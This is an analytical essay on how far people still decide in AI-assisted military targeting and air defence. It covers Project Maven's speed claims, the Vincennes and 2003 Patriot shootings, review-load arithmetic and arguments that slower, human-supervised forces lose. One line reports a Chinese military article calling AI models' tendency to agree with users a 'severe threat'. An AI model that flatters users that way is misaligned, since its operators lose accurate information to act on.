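During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, a targeting cell with more than 2,000 staff handled urgent targets, and many regard it as the most efficient in American history. Probasco reports that the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, using Maven, matched its performance with about 20 people in an exercise series called Scarlet Dragon. Her team attended one exercise and interviewed members of the corps, Pentagon officials and contractors in 2023 and early 2024, so the comparison comes largely from the people who built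 and used the system.

The comparison is also between exercises, which end with live fire at practice targets, and a war. The figure of 20 leaves out people elsewhere who keep the software running, and at least 21 companies had helped build it. Pfaff, who watched the corps' experiments for four years, cites the same study but says only that the work had previously needed significantly more people. A large reduction in staff seems likely, but this evidence is too weak to establish a hundredfold reduction in a real war.

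Claims about speed are harder to compare because they measure different things. GZERO Media (2026) gives Manson's estimate of how much the system can process. She says this capacity rose fivefold when the system gained large language models, including Claude, made by the American company Anthropic. The other figures come mostly from American officials, and several concern Operation Epic Fury, the 2026 US campaign against Iran.

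| When | Figure | Who gave it | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 1,000 an hour | Army leaders, in Probasco | Decisions to choose or dismiss a target, as a hope |
| May 2025 | 1,000 an hour | Whitworth, in Breaking Defense | The same decisions, as a "new vision" |
| March 2026 | 1,000 an hour | Whitworth, second-hand in Tom's Hardware | Recommendations the software can generate |
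| May 2026 | 1,000 a day, then 5,000 with language models | Manson, in GZERO Media | Targets the system can process |
| September 2026 | 13,000 in 38 days | The Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, in Harper | Targets struck with Maven's help |
| October 2026 | More than 2,000 in 96 hours | Defense officials, in Terrill | Targets identified with Maven and bombed |

The figure of 1,000 an hour was first a goal for people and later described what software can produce. These are very different achievements, because software can generate a recommendation that no one reads. The wartime figures are much lower. Thirteen thousand targets in 38 days is about 340 a day, whereas 1,000 an hour would be 24,000 a day. CSIS says Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times what was possible before. Staff had presumably prepared many of those targets before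 the war, as they do for planned strikes, so the first-day total is weak evidence of how quickly Maven can find new ones. None of these figures shows how many of the targets were the right ones.

CSIS thinks Maven can speed up targeting without sacrificing rigour or judgement, but Manson is less confident. According to GZERO Media, she says the process is moving so fast that people's ability to cross-check is quietly eroding. Neither CSIS nor Manson gives an error rate.

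Tom's Hardware reports that NATO acquired a version of the Maven Smart System in March 2025 and used it in an exercise called Steadfast Duel. The U.S. Army's Next Generation Command and Control programme, which is at an earlier stage, uses AI to connect command posts, weapons and data at different levels. Pfaff writes that in its Ivy Sting exercises the Army first linked one firing system to one command node and has since linked three systems to six nodes. The Army plans to add sensors, logistics and casualty evacuation in later exercises. These figures do not show whether the connections helped commanders understand the battle better.

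### Moving the decision upstream

*AI Enabled Decisions*, a 2022 article in E-International Relations, argues that decisions are outputs of a process. Debates about military AI often focus more narrowly on the moment when an officer approves or refuses a strike. The article compares the process to a recipe, in which using chilli powder instead of nutmeg changes the dinner before anyone sits down to eat. If software helps sort the reports and list the options, its design affects the outcome before an officer is asked to approve anything.

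Armies did some of this before they had AI. American planners identify "decision points", moments in an operation when they expect the commander to have to choose. They list the likely options in advance, often in a table that matches events to responses. For example, if the enemy reaches the river, the table may offer the commander a choice between blowing up the bridge and sending in the reserve. As E-International Relations points out, this saves time but can make the command inflexible. The officer who drew up the table has narrowed the commander's choice, perhaps days before.

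An officer can approve only the targets that reach the screen, and judges them largely by what is displayed there. The thresholds, merging rules and rankings used in fusion determine both, so the people who set them share in the decision, even if they never see the target. *Losing the Loop*, from INSS, a research institute at the US National Defense University, likewise warns that "decision space becomes increasingly shaped before humans engage".

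In Maven's case, these people are numerous and scattered. The NGA has produced computer-vision models, companies have supplied other algorithms, and users can choose which algorithms to run. In 2026 Anthropic, which supplied the language models, refused to drop contract terms restricting mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon responded by labelling the company a supply-chain risk, which requires vendors to remove Claude from their Pentagon work, and President Trump gave federal agencies six months to stop using it. Anthropic challenged the label in court. It was still supplying the models when CSIS was writing. A replacement model might find different patterns in the same detections, so a contract dispute could change what appears on an officer's screen.

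A more formal version of the argument uses a law from W. Ross Ashby, a British pioneer of cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things. *Evolution or Revolution*, a paper on the UK government's website, gives the law as the requirement that an effective controller have similar variety to the system it seeks to control. Variety here means roughly the number of different states something can be in. If three kinds of visitor each need a different response, a guard who can only open or close a gate must get at least one kind wrong. More generally, if *D* situations each need a different response and the controller has only *R* responses, it will get at least *D* − *R* situations wrong.

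A battle can take far more forms than a commander can keep track of, so a filter has to merge them into a manageable number. Once it has merged two situations, the commander cannot respond to them differently. For example, an icon marked "launcher, 90%" may stand for two independent reports, one report counted twice, reports about two neighbouring lorries, or an entry in an old database. The first might justify a strike, while the others call for another look. The filter's designer, by deciding which situations look alike, therefore does part of the commander's job of controlling the force.

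Ashby's law allows a filter to discard information, as long as it preserves the differences that would change the right response. A commander does not need to know the colour of every lorry, for example. The controller also need not be a person, so someone who favours automation could use the law to argue that only software has enough variety to regulate forces in a fast battle. The law supports the claim that designers share in control, but it does not settle whether they should.

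### Staffs have always filtered

Commanders have never seen the raw data. An intelligence officer who picks three of forty overnight reports for the morning briefing has the same kind of power as an engineer who sets the threshold for which detections appear on the screen. The officer may also be tired, attached to a theory about the enemy, or reluctant to bring the general bad news.

Older methods were often worse. In what he admits is a deliberate straw man, Pfaff describes separate staff sections that each handled their own signals or logistics data and had to reconcile them in repeated briefings while the enemy kept moving. But the drone footage really did go unwatched, which was a poor way to filter it because nobody had chosen what to lose. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, says analysts used to spend 97% of their time assembling data and 3% analysing them.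 Cukor is an enthusiast, but if his estimate is even roughly right, software could give people more time to question what they are shown.

So it is hard to argue that filtering itself takes decisions away from commanders. But one important difference between software filters and staffs is scale. A biased intelligence officer misleads one headquarters, whereas a change to a default setting in Maven could affect what thousands of people see, although local units can adjust some of it.

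Software also makes its mistakes more uniformly. Suppose that ten analysts, working independently, each misidentify one lorry in ten. Given 100 lorries with the same unusual crane, they will get about ten wrong, and colleagues will probably notice that they disagree. A program with the same error rate over all lorries may get all 100 wrong, because the crane causes the same error each time. Every screen will show the same label, so there will be no disagreement to notice. However, engineers can correct a shared error for everyone at once. Soldiers in the 18th Airborne Corps noticed that changing weather was making an algorithm less accurate, and they worked with the developers to improve it quickly. Someone has to notice the problem first, though, which is harder when an enemy is trying to keep the weakness secret than when the weather changes.

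The last difference is whether anyone can question the filter. A commander can ask an intelligence officer where the second report came from, and may learn a good deal from a hesitant answer. Software sometimes allows a better check. Pfaff points out that if a program labels something a tank, an operator can look at the image. He contrasts such puzzles, which have answers that more data can help find, with mysteries such as what the enemy intends. Nobody can check a prediction of the enemy's intentions against a photograph, and a system may offer a plausible one without letting users see the reasoning behind it. An officer can ask a language model a follow-up question, but a fluent explanation may not describe how the model reached its answer.

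The launcher in the valley is a puzzle, so the officer mainly needs to be able to open the icon and find the original reports. If the system has kept them, it may take only seconds to see that both came from the same drone. If it has kept only the merged estimate, the officer cannot find this out from the screen.

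## When there is too little time, or too many targets, for a person to decide

Many people now argue that direct human control of engagements has become impractical. In a typical example, an opinion article in The Cipher Brief, an American national-security publication, argues that a person cannot go through all the intelligence the software processed, certainly not at the speed of the operation, so in many cases the human review exists only on paper.

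This argument tends to mix two complaints. One is that the decision window is too short, as when a missile arrives half a minute after it appears on radar. The other is that the review load is too great. Review load is the number of proposals to be checked in a period multiplied by the time each check takes. An officer may be unable to check ten thousand targets even with a whole day to do it. More officers would help with the targets, but they would not add any time to respond to the missile.

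### From the horizon to the ship

Radar waves travel in nearly straight lines, so a ship cannot see a low-flying missile until it comes over the horizon. The atmosphere bends the waves slightly downwards, which helps a little. With that included, the distance in kilometres is roughly

*d* ≈ 4.12 × (√*h*₁ + √*h*₂)

where *h*₁ and *h*₂ are the heights of the radar and the missile in metres. For a radar at 20 metres and a missile at 5 metres, the formula gives about 27.6 km. A missile flying at 300 metres a second, a little below the speed of sound, covers that distance in about 92 seconds. At 1,000 metres a second it takes 28.

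The crew cannot spend all of that time deciding. Suppose the radar needs 10 seconds to establish a track, and the captain wants to destroy the missile at least 5 km from the ship. An interceptor that averages 1,000 metres a second takes 5 seconds to cover that distance. The slower missile then leaves about 60 seconds for a decision, and the faster one about 8. If the captain also wants time to see whether the first interceptor missed before firing a second, the faster missile leaves no time for a decision.

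Some incoming weapons leave more time. A propeller-driven drone flying 100 metres up at 50 metres a second would cross the same ship's horizon about 20 minutes before it arrived. The radar might not detect something so small at that distance, but the crew could still have minutes to look at it.

American crews have faced both kinds of weapon in the Red Sea since 2023, when the Houthis, who control much of Yemen, began attacking ships there. They have also faced ballistic missiles, which are less affected by the horizon because they descend from high altitude. Vice Admiral Brad Cooper told the television programme *60 Minutes* that a destroyer captain has about 9 to 15 seconds to decide whether to shoot one down, according to Rev's *Inside Look at U.S. Navy Response to Houthi Red Sea Attacks Transcript*. Commander Justin Smith, captain of the USS *Mason*, said his ship could see such missiles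 one to two minutes out, so tracking, identification and the interceptor's flight must take up most of that time. These are round figures from interviews, not measurements, but they are close to the calculated times.

In January 2024 a cruise missile got within a mile of the USS *Gravely* before the ship's close-in gun destroyed it. US ships had previously intercepted such missiles at eight miles or more, officials told CNN (*US warship had close call with Houthi missile in Red Sea*, in Style Magazine). At 300 metres a second, a missile covers eight miles in about 43 seconds and one mile in about 5.

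The difficulty in these fights seems to have been the short time to decide on each weapon more than the number of weapons. Task & Purpose, an American military news site, mentions twelve attack drones and two land-attack cruise missiles that the Houthis fired over ten hours. Spread evenly, those fourteen weapons would have come about 43 minutes apart. But attackers prefer to send weapons in groups, and a large enough group makes both problems worse.

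### A decision made by choosing a mode

Air-defence crews have little time to decide, so they make part of the decision before the missile appears. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) explains how this works in Patriot, the US Army's main air and missile defence system, which he studied for more than 35 years as an engineering psychologist. Patriot waits for an operator's authorisation to fire in semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. The operator can also abort the interceptor after launch.

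Aegis, the combat system on American cruisers and destroyers, lets officers load rules in advance for labelling and engaging contacts. Supervisors can still override its pairing of targets with weapons, according to *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show*, an article from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. The last layer of defence is the close-in gun, which can find, track and fire at a target by itself once the crew allows it to.

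A ship may use several of these arrangements at once. When the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an airliner with missiles in 1988, the captain personally made the decisions about the missiles. The ship also had two close-in guns. According to Fogarty (1988), *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight*, one was out of order and the other was in automatic anti-aircraft mode with "hold fire" on, which kept it from shooting.

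The power to stop an automatic weapon is worth more when the operator has more time to use it. An operator who begins to doubt a Patriot engagement at long range may have 20 seconds while the interceptor is in flight. A sailor watching a close-in gun fire at something a mile away has perhaps five seconds to notice that it is the wrong target and react. For the gun, the human decision is effectively the one to lift the hold on firing, and whoever lifts it judges the general situation (whether an attack is likely, whether a friendly helicopter is nearby) without having seen the target.

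Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Almost anything arriving there in a nuclear war would have been a warhead. Patriot works lower down, among airliners and friendly aircraft, where a wrong classification is much more likely. Hawley calls Patriot's engagement rules "brittle", meaning they handle unusual or ambiguous situations unreliably. When the Army first fielded Patriot, its guidance was not to use automatic mode. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War because Iraqi ballistic missiles were too fast for the semi-automatic procedure.

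### Seven minutes on the *Vincennes*

On 3 July 1988 the *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing the roughly 290 people on board. Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the official investigation, which reconstructed the engagement almost second by second from the ship's data tapes.

The *Vincennes* was already fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that civilian and military aircraft shared. Iran had recently moved F-14 fighters there. The ship's radar detected the airliner 47 nautical miles (87 km) away and approaching, and an operator labelled it "unknown, assumed enemy". Another operator checked the airline timetable, which was little help because the flight was 27 minutes late.

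Aircraft carry transponders that answer a radio query with a code, in a system called identification friend or foe (IFF). Throughout its flight, the airliner gave the same code, of a type that civilian aircraft use. But the operator querying it had set his equipment to listen for replies from the airliner's position near the runway, and he left it set there for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew on. He then received a code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14s, probably from a military aircraft still on the ground. He announced that the aircraft was an F-14, and most of the people in the control room accepted this.

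The crew radioed repeated warnings. Nobody answered, and Fogarty thinks the airline pilot, busy with the climb, was probably not listening to the distress frequency. One officer jumped up and said the contact might be a commercial aircraft, and the captain, Will Rogers, raised his hand to acknowledge this. Meanwhile one of the ship's guns had jammed, and the ship turned so hard to aim the other at the gunboats that books fell off the desks.

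Rogers had told his superiors that he would fire at 20 nautical miles unless the aircraft turned away. When it reached that distance he held off, because it was giving off none of the radar signals he expected from a fighter. Then a petty officer began reporting that the aircraft was descending towards the ship, although the petty officer's own console showed that it was climbing. Rogers's air-defence adviser passed the report on without checking the readout in front of him. Rogers fired when the aircraft was about 10 nautical miles away.

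Seven minutes and five seconds had passed since the radar first detected the airliner, and about three minutes and 40 seconds since Rogers first heard of a possible threat. General George Crist, the head of US Central Command, estimated that Rogers had less than a minute to make his final decision. Fogarty concluded that if Rogers had relied only on the data in the ship's computer, he might not have fired.

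Navy medical officers suggested "scenario fulfilment" as an explanation, meaning that once the petty officer was sure an F-14 was attacking, he unconsciously changed what he saw to fit. The error was harder to catch because the large screens in front of the captain could not show altitude in real time, and anyone who wanted it had to look at a small numerical readout. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* pointed out that the Pentagon's first public account included the false report of a descent.

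A later history from the Naval History and Heritage Command, *The Fog of War*, gives a different explanation. In its account, the *Vincennes* first tracked the airliner as number 4474. The system then adopted another ship's number for it, 4131, and gave 4474 to a distant American jet. When Rogers asked about 4474, he heard that it was descending at 450 knots, which was true of the jet. Fogarty had ruled out two aircraft carrying the number 4131 at once, but that would not exclude this mix-up. His timeline shows an operator calling up 4474 for five seconds, when the number belonged to an aircraft 110 nautical miles away flying at 448 knots. If the later history is right, people still misunderstood correct data, but the system had made the misunderstanding easy by reusing a number during an engagement.

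Leaving the decision to Aegis would not necessarily have saved the airliner, because Aegis could not tell an airliner from a fighter. Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, noted that nobody had ever claimed it could. In automatic mode, its response would have depended on the rules that officers had loaded. Under a rule to fire at any unidentified aircraft that came within 20 nautical miles and did not respond to warnings, Aegis would have shot down the airliner sooner than Rogers did, since he let the plane come closer than that before firing. Aegis would have held fire if the rule had also required the aircraft to be descending.

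Crowe and Crist disagreed about how much the false altitude mattered. Crist thought the last report of a descent may have been pivotal. Crowe doubted that any one piece of information would have settled the matter, because a climbing aircraft at that height could still have attacked. If Crowe was right, even a perfect display might not have saved Flight 655.

Lack of time is only part of the explanation. Rogers had nearly eight times the 28 seconds that a fast sea-skimming missile would allow, but he spent most of it on the gunboats. Reading one number off a console takes only a couple of seconds. The decision to send a cruiser close to an airfield had also shortened the time available. Crowe observed that the long range of the Aegis radar normally gives a crew extra time, and that a ship operating near an airfield loses much of it.

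### Two Patriot shootings

The crew of the *Vincennes* reached the wrong conclusion despite correct sensor data. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot's classifications were wrong, and its crews failed to correct them.

Early on 23 March, local time, a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait as the second aircraft of a pair. A Patriot battery classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, so the battery's crew believed it was heading for them. They queried its IFF, got no reply, and fired. The interceptor killed both airmen. According to the UK Ministry of Defence summary, the track had met every criterion in the system, and firing complied with the rules for self-defence.

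The IFF check did not help the Patriot crew tell the Tornado from an enemy missile, because the Tornado's transponder had failed and a missile would not have replied either. The Tornado's crew seems to have thought the transponder was working. The classification criteria were also too broad. According to The Cove, an Australian Army education site, they covered missiles from all over the world. Hansard (2004), the record of the British Parliament, lists the failed transponder and the broad criteria among several contributing factors.

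The battery was also operating alone because of a problem with its communications equipment, FlightGlobal reports. With working communications, its operators might have been told that two Tornados were on their way home. The operators were newly trained and monitoring up to 50 tracks.

Accounts differ widely on how long they had. FlightGlobal gives less than a minute for the decision. The Cove gives three minutes from classification to destruction, which may be a different interval. Americans for Responsible Innovation says less than ten seconds passed between detection and impact. That is hard to believe, because FlightGlobal puts the Tornado 25 km away when it was hit, and to cover that distance in ten seconds an interceptor starting from rest would have to average more than seven times the speed of sound.

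After this shooting, commanders wanted another check before any further launch. They left batteries in automatic mode but had crews put the launchers on standby, so that none could fire until someone brought it back to ready. Then radar interference produced a false track that Patriot took for a ballistic missile. The officer directing the battalion's fire ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." Hawley says the officer only meant to prepare. But with the batteries in automatic mode and a target already in the system, bringing a launcher to ready made it fire. The interceptor flew towards the false track, and its seeker found a US Navy F/A-18. The Register (2004) reports that the pilot, Nathan White, died on his way back to the USS *Kitty Hawk*.

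Commanders had added a human decision, but the officer who made it did not know he was making it. An Army board later said he should have stopped the interceptor in flight. Hawley considers this hindsight. He doubts that the crew ever knew it had shot at an aircraft, and says that both crews trusted the system, as the Army had trained them to do. In his view, an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automatic, whatever mode it is in.

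Better training would help, but Hawley is no longer sure what adequate training for this job would be. Major General Michael Vane described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". People are bad at watching a system that is nearly always right and stepping in when it is wrong.

After the second shooting, the US Air Force forbade Patriot units to fire without its specific permission, even in self-defence. That protected aircraft, but ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for anyone to ask permission. The order therefore restored human control by giving up much of the defence against the weapons for which Patriot most needed its automatic mode, although Iraq happened to fire no more ballistic missiles.

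Hawley thinks that mode is necessary against a large salvo of ballistic missiles, which would overwhelm operators who insisted on handling each one, but he objects to using it when the sky is full of other things. This suggests automating fire against missiles and keeping people in charge of fire against aircraft, which is roughly what Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes. It wants at least five seconds between a machine's recommendation to use lethal force and the engagement, with an exemption for defences against incoming munitions. It bases the five-second figure largely on studies of drivers taking back control of automated cars. Those drivers understand very little of their surroundings in under three seconds, and their understanding improves little after about seven.

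The rule would not have covered the shooting that the group cites to support it. Patriot had misclassified the Tornado as an incoming munition, so the exemption would have applied. A rule that depends on the type of approaching object is only as reliable as the classification.

### A thousand nominations a day

On land, the difficulty is usually the number of targets. Suppose that software nominates 1,000 targets a day and each needs a 15-minute check. The checks would take 250 person-hours a day, which would require about 32 reviewers on eight-hour shifts. If each check took 20 seconds, one person could finish the list in under six hours, but probably wouldn't catch many errors. Whether 1,000 targets are too many therefore depends on how many reviewers a commander assigns and how carefully they are expected to check each target.

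The same calculation makes the wartime figures for Maven look less overwhelming. At 15 minutes each, eleven reviewers could have checked the roughly 340 targets a day that the Pentagon counted in the 2026 campaign against Iran. Even checking 1,000 targets an hour around the clock would take about 750 reviewers, well under half the staff of the American targeting cell for the 2003 invasion of Iraq. An armed force that replaces most of its targeting staff with software is largely responsible if nobody then has time to check the targets.

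In some ways, these sums understate the difficulty of reviewing every target. Fifteen minutes is an assumption, and a target in a crowded neighbourhood may need days of work. Trained reviewers are scarce and need breaks. The Pentagon's count also leaves out rejected nominations, which take reviewers' time too. But they only have to review targets as fast as the weapons can strike them. If the available aircraft can hit 300 targets tomorrow, the other 700 nominations can wait.

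The Cipher Brief article raises a more basic objection, which adding staff would not resolve. It argues that reviewers either redo the software's work, which leaves little reason to use the software, or add little themselves. But checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. Software may search a day of satellite images and find a launcher that an analyst can confirm by looking at one image. The objection is stronger when the answer is harder to check, as when software infers from phone records that a man belongs to an armed group. Reviewers who check only the targets the software nominated also can't find the ones it missed.

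Reviewers who can keep up on average may also fall behind in the busiest hours. Eleven reviewers on duty at a time can check 44 targets an hour, which is just enough for 1,000 spread evenly over a day. If 300 arrive in a single hour, the last in the queue waits almost six hours. By then a mobile missile launcher will probably have moved, though a bridge will still be there. The commander can have reviewers check the launchers first, bring in more people, or choose to let some targets go, though that may have serious consequences, especially against an enemy who decides faster.

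People can still decide on planned strikes in most cases, because planning takes days and the commander sets the pace. A five-second minimum per target would do little to protect that time, since one person could meet it for a thousand targets in less than an hour and a half.

Dynamic strikes are harder to judge. If the launcher in the valley will stay in the open for ten minutes, a reviewer who is free and has the original images to hand can complete a five-minute check. If twenty other nominations are ahead of it, the check will come too late. The target's movements limit the time available, and staffing determines how much of that time is left when someone starts the check.

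The claim is strongest for defence against fast missiles, particularly in salvos, weaker for slow drones, and weaker still for aircraft that might be carrying passengers. A commander who has only half a minute to respond to a missile should not assume that every contact is as urgent.

### More warning, more tracks

Data fusion can give a ship more time to decide by letting it use data from other sensors. By the formula above, a radar on an aircraft at 3,000 metres could detect the same sea-skimming missile from about 235 km away. If the enemy launched the missile from at least that far away and it flew at 1,000 metres a second, the ship would have almost four minutes before it arrived, instead of 28 seconds. The *Vincennes* had no such help. An American radar aircraft was in the air, but its radar could not cover the whole Gulf, and it sent the ship no data.

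Warning can also come hours ahead. Cooper told a conference that in the six to nine hours before the destroyer USS *Stockdale* came under Houthi attack, its crew used data analysis from a naval base at least three times to adjust the ship's radar and tactics (Defense One, 2025). This let the crew make some decisions before the attack that they would otherwise have had to make during it or not make at all.

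A wider view also takes in more traffic. A circle with a radius of 235 km has about 72 times the area of one with a radius of 27.6 km, so it contains about 72 times as many ships and aircraft if traffic is spread evenly. Nearly all of them are harmless. In the week after the *Vincennes* shooting, at least 1,775 commercial flights passed through a single air-traffic centre in the region, or about one every six minutes. Detecting contacts farther away gives people more time to decide about each one, but the number of contacts can leave them with a heavy review load.

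That is usually a good exchange, because staff and software can divide a workload but not a 28-second window. But someone has to use the extra minutes to check the doubtful contacts. The frigate USS *Sides*, about 18 nautical miles from the *Vincennes*, was tracking the same airliner, and its captain judged it to be civilian. According to the Navy's later history, he assumed that the *Vincennes*, with its better radar, had a better picture than he did, and he kept his assessment to himself.

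## Whether the slower side loses

A radio call from the *Sides* would have taken a few seconds and might have saved the people on Flight 655. Many military writers nevertheless regard time spent on human judgement as a danger in its own right, because they expect future enemies to do without it. Their argument has three premises:

1. The side that completes its decisions faster wins.
2. The human decision is the slowest step.
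3. A rival will remove that step.

If all three are true, a force that keeps people deciding will lose.

### Hyperwar and software patches

John Allen, a retired US Marine general, and Amir Husain, the founder of an AI company, expect the side whose machines act more autonomously to have the decisive edge in what they call "hyperwar". In *On Hyperwar*, a 2017 article for the U.S. Naval Institute, they use the term for a conflict in which people make almost none of the decisions in the OODA loop, so each cycle takes almost no time.

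They illustrate this with two fictional attacks on an American destroyer. In the first, set in 2018, a swarm of autonomous weapons overwhelms the crew within minutes and the captain abandons ship. In the second, set in 2027, the ship's software detects the cyberattack that opens the assault, and the ship survives with damage and casualties. Afterwards the captain reflects that almost every step that needed a human decision had put the ship at risk, yet he had released the defensive drones himself, with a sweep of his hand. The first ship had lost its sensors and most of its defences to a cyberattack that nobody noticed, so quicker decisions would have done little to help its crew.

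The Cipher Brief published a more careful version of this argument in 2026, starting with cyber defence. An industry tracker called the Zero Day Clock measures the average time between the disclosure of a software flaw and the first observed attack that exploits it. That average fell below a year around 2021, below a month in 2025, and below a day in 2026, and is projected to reach one minute by 2028. Software can now both find flaws and write repairs, but a person usually reviews each repair before anyone installs it. The Cipher Brief argues that in some situations this review ensures defeat.

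Cyber defence is probably the best case for the argument that the slower side loses, because no weapon has to travel to its target and defenders can often undo a bad patch, unlike a bad strike. But the tracker shows only how fast attackers have become. It doesn't show how much of the defenders' time goes on review rather than on testing a patch and installing it on thousands of machines. The Cipher Brief argues that people should keep most military decisions and warns against full autonomy without evidence that the systems work, but it also says that full human control against a machine-speed enemy guarantees defeat.

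### Boyd put orientation first

Popular evidence for the first premise comes from history. Military Times (2026), in *‘Flashpoint Campaigns: Cold War’ is the ultimate OODA Loop wargame*, attributes France's defeat in 1940 largely to a command system that always lagged behind the German tank divisions. In the computer game it reviews, a NATO player might wait 14 minutes between chances to give orders and a Soviet player 23, so over about five hours and 20 minutes NATO gets 23 chances and the Soviets get 14. The designers wrote that advantage into the rules, so the game illustrates the premise but doesn't test it.

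The German campaign in France is better evidence that speed helps, but the Germans achieved it with people still making the decisions. Simonetti and Tripodi (2020), in *Automation and the Future of Command and Control*, describe how the German army left decisions to junior leaders and used radio to coordinate them.

Boyd did not think speed was everything. Johnson (2022), in *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines*, contrasts the simple circle most people know with the fuller diagram Boyd presented in 1995. In the fuller diagram, orientation is the understanding that people bring to new information from their culture and experience, and it influences what they look for, what they decide and how they act. Boyd also expected higher headquarters to work at a slower rhythm than the units below them, to keep the whole force coherent. And he wanted to slow the enemy down. As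 *Colonel John Boyd’s Thoughts on Disruption* explains, doubt and uncertainty make an opponent's orientation slower and worse, so a force can gain time by deceiving the enemy without speeding up its own decisions.

Johnson concludes that automating the loop risks neglecting its most important part. Machine learning relies on patterns in past data, but data on war are often sparse or misleading, and an enemy will try to break any patterns. People can work out a plausible explanation for something they have never seen before. A system that cannot do this may act quickly on an outdated assessment.

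This is a good reason to doubt that the faster side always wins. Johnson's stronger claim, that machines cannot supply the understanding at all, is less certain because it depends on how well particular systems handle unfamiliar situations, which may have changed since 2022. People also orient badly at times, as the *Vincennes* crew did when they mistook an airliner for a fighter. And a crew facing a missile half a minute away must have done most of their orienting beforehand, so speed matters a great deal in the steps that remain.

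White (2026) argues in *Untying the OODA Loop*, an article from the US Army War College, that the loop may be disappearing. First, software merges observing and orienting into recognition, as when an F-35 fighter combines its sensor data into one picture on the pilot's visor. Next, it starts to anticipate what the enemy might do. Finally, it calculates a single prediction with a confidence score and acts automatically if the score passes a threshold that someone chose earlier. In this account, the process no longer cycles but goes directly from prediction to action, and it doesn't require an explanation of why the enemy is doing what the system predicts.

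White counts Aegis, the Phalanx close-in gun and Israel's Iron Dome as early examples. But these systems predict where a missile will be in a few seconds, which is mostly physics and much easier than predicting what an enemy commander intends. Phalanx also still gets feedback on its aim, though not on whether it should be shooting at that target.

Acting on predictions does not require giving up such feedback. A model published in the Dutch journal Militaire Spectator also begins with a prediction, but includes a deliberate search for signs that the prediction was wrong.

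### One minute out of twelve

Acting takes a while with most weapons. The Cipher Brief omits this step when it says software can reduce observing and orienting to almost nothing, leaving the human decision as the limit on speed. Suppose a drone finds a mobile missile launcher. Staff need two minutes to identify and locate it, and three more to move the coordinates from the intelligence network to the artillery's. An officer takes one minute to approve the strike. The rocket battery needs four minutes to receive the order and aim, and the rocket takes two minutes to fly 84 km at an average of 700 metres a second. The strike takes 12 minutes, or 11 without the officer's decision.

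The officer's minute changes the result only if the launcher leaves during that last minute. How often this happens depends on how long launchers stay put. Suppose they stay for an average of *m* minutes after the drone finds them, and are equally likely to leave at any moment, however long they have already been there. The chance that a launcher is still there after *t* minutes is then

*P* = e^(−*t*/*m*)

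The table applies this to 100 launchers. It compares the rocket battery with an armed drone already overhead, which needs only 30 seconds plus the time the officer takes to decide.

| Average stay | Time for the rest of the strike | Hits without the officer's minute | Hits with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 11 minutes | 69 | 67 |
| 30 minutes | 30 seconds | 98 | 95 |
| 2 minutes | 11 minutes | Fewer than 1 | Fewer than 1 |
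| 2 minutes | 30 seconds | 78 | 47 |

These figures are invented and assume that a weapon always hits a launcher that is still there. But they show that the minute spent on human approval makes a strike much less likely to succeed only when the target is fleeting and every other step is already fast. In the third row, the battery is too slow whether or not anyone has to approve the strike. As armed forces speed up the other steps, more of their strikes will resemble the last row, so the second premise may become truer.

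Much staff time currently goes to work that involves no decisions. In Militär Debatt's *Loopen bakom OODA* (2026), two Swedish officers complain about hunting for documents, updating slides and moving information between systems with different security levels. Automating these tasks would save time without taking judgement away from people.

Over a campaign, movement and supply take far longer than approvals. A brigade driving 200 km at 20 km an hour needs ten hours. If the battery has twelve rockets and will get no more until tomorrow, approving strikes faster only makes it run out sooner. Even where the force misses some targets because the officer takes a minute to check, it does not necessarily lose the war, and it may still do better overall if the check stops it from wasting scarce rockets on lorries.

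### What Chinese officers write

The Cipher Brief warns that adversaries may let machines complete the whole loop, but gives no example of an army that has done so. The Chinese military, an obvious candidate, mostly insists on human command in its official writing.

Lim (2026), in *China’s Military Says AI Can’t Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, searched more than 145,000 articles from the *People's Liberation Army Daily*, the official newspaper of the commission that runs China's armed forces. Articles on AI that explicitly reserved the final decision or responsibility for a human commander rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025. Much of that rise reflects growing interest in the subject, since articles mentioning AI or uncrewed systems rose from 967 to 2,513. Still, the newspaper kept publishing the principle as its coverage of AI grew. One 2025 article argues that only a human commander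 can bear the risk and responsibility of war, which is close to Pigeau and McCann's position.

Lim's count relies on keywords, and nothing appears in the newspaper without official authorisation. The count therefore shows what the Chinese military is willing to commit to in public, which may differ from what officers believe or what their software does. The newspaper has also carried other views. Johnson cites researchers who argued in it that AI would automate the loop for autonomous weapons, as part of a wider trend towards machines replacing human judgement.

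Chinese specialists have given more detailed reasons for caution. *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), draws on 59 Chinese journal articles from 2020 to 2022 by officers, defence engineers and academics. Many of these writers saw AI as a chance to catch up with or overtake the United States, but several doubted that their own forces could build trustworthy systems or keep communications working in a major war. They also worried about weak testing and feared that untrustworthy systems could cause harms such as friendly fire, civilian deaths and escalation. The South China Morning Post reports that an article in the *People's Liberation Army Daily* called AI models' tendency to agree with their users a "severe threat".

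Purchasing is better evidence of what the Chinese military wants. CSET's *China's Military AI Wish List* examines thousands of its procurement requests from 2023 and 2024 and finds demand for decision support, data fusion and other tools that would speed up decisions. The United States is buying much the same things. China's demand for these tools does not necessarily mean it has chosen to take people out of its decisions.

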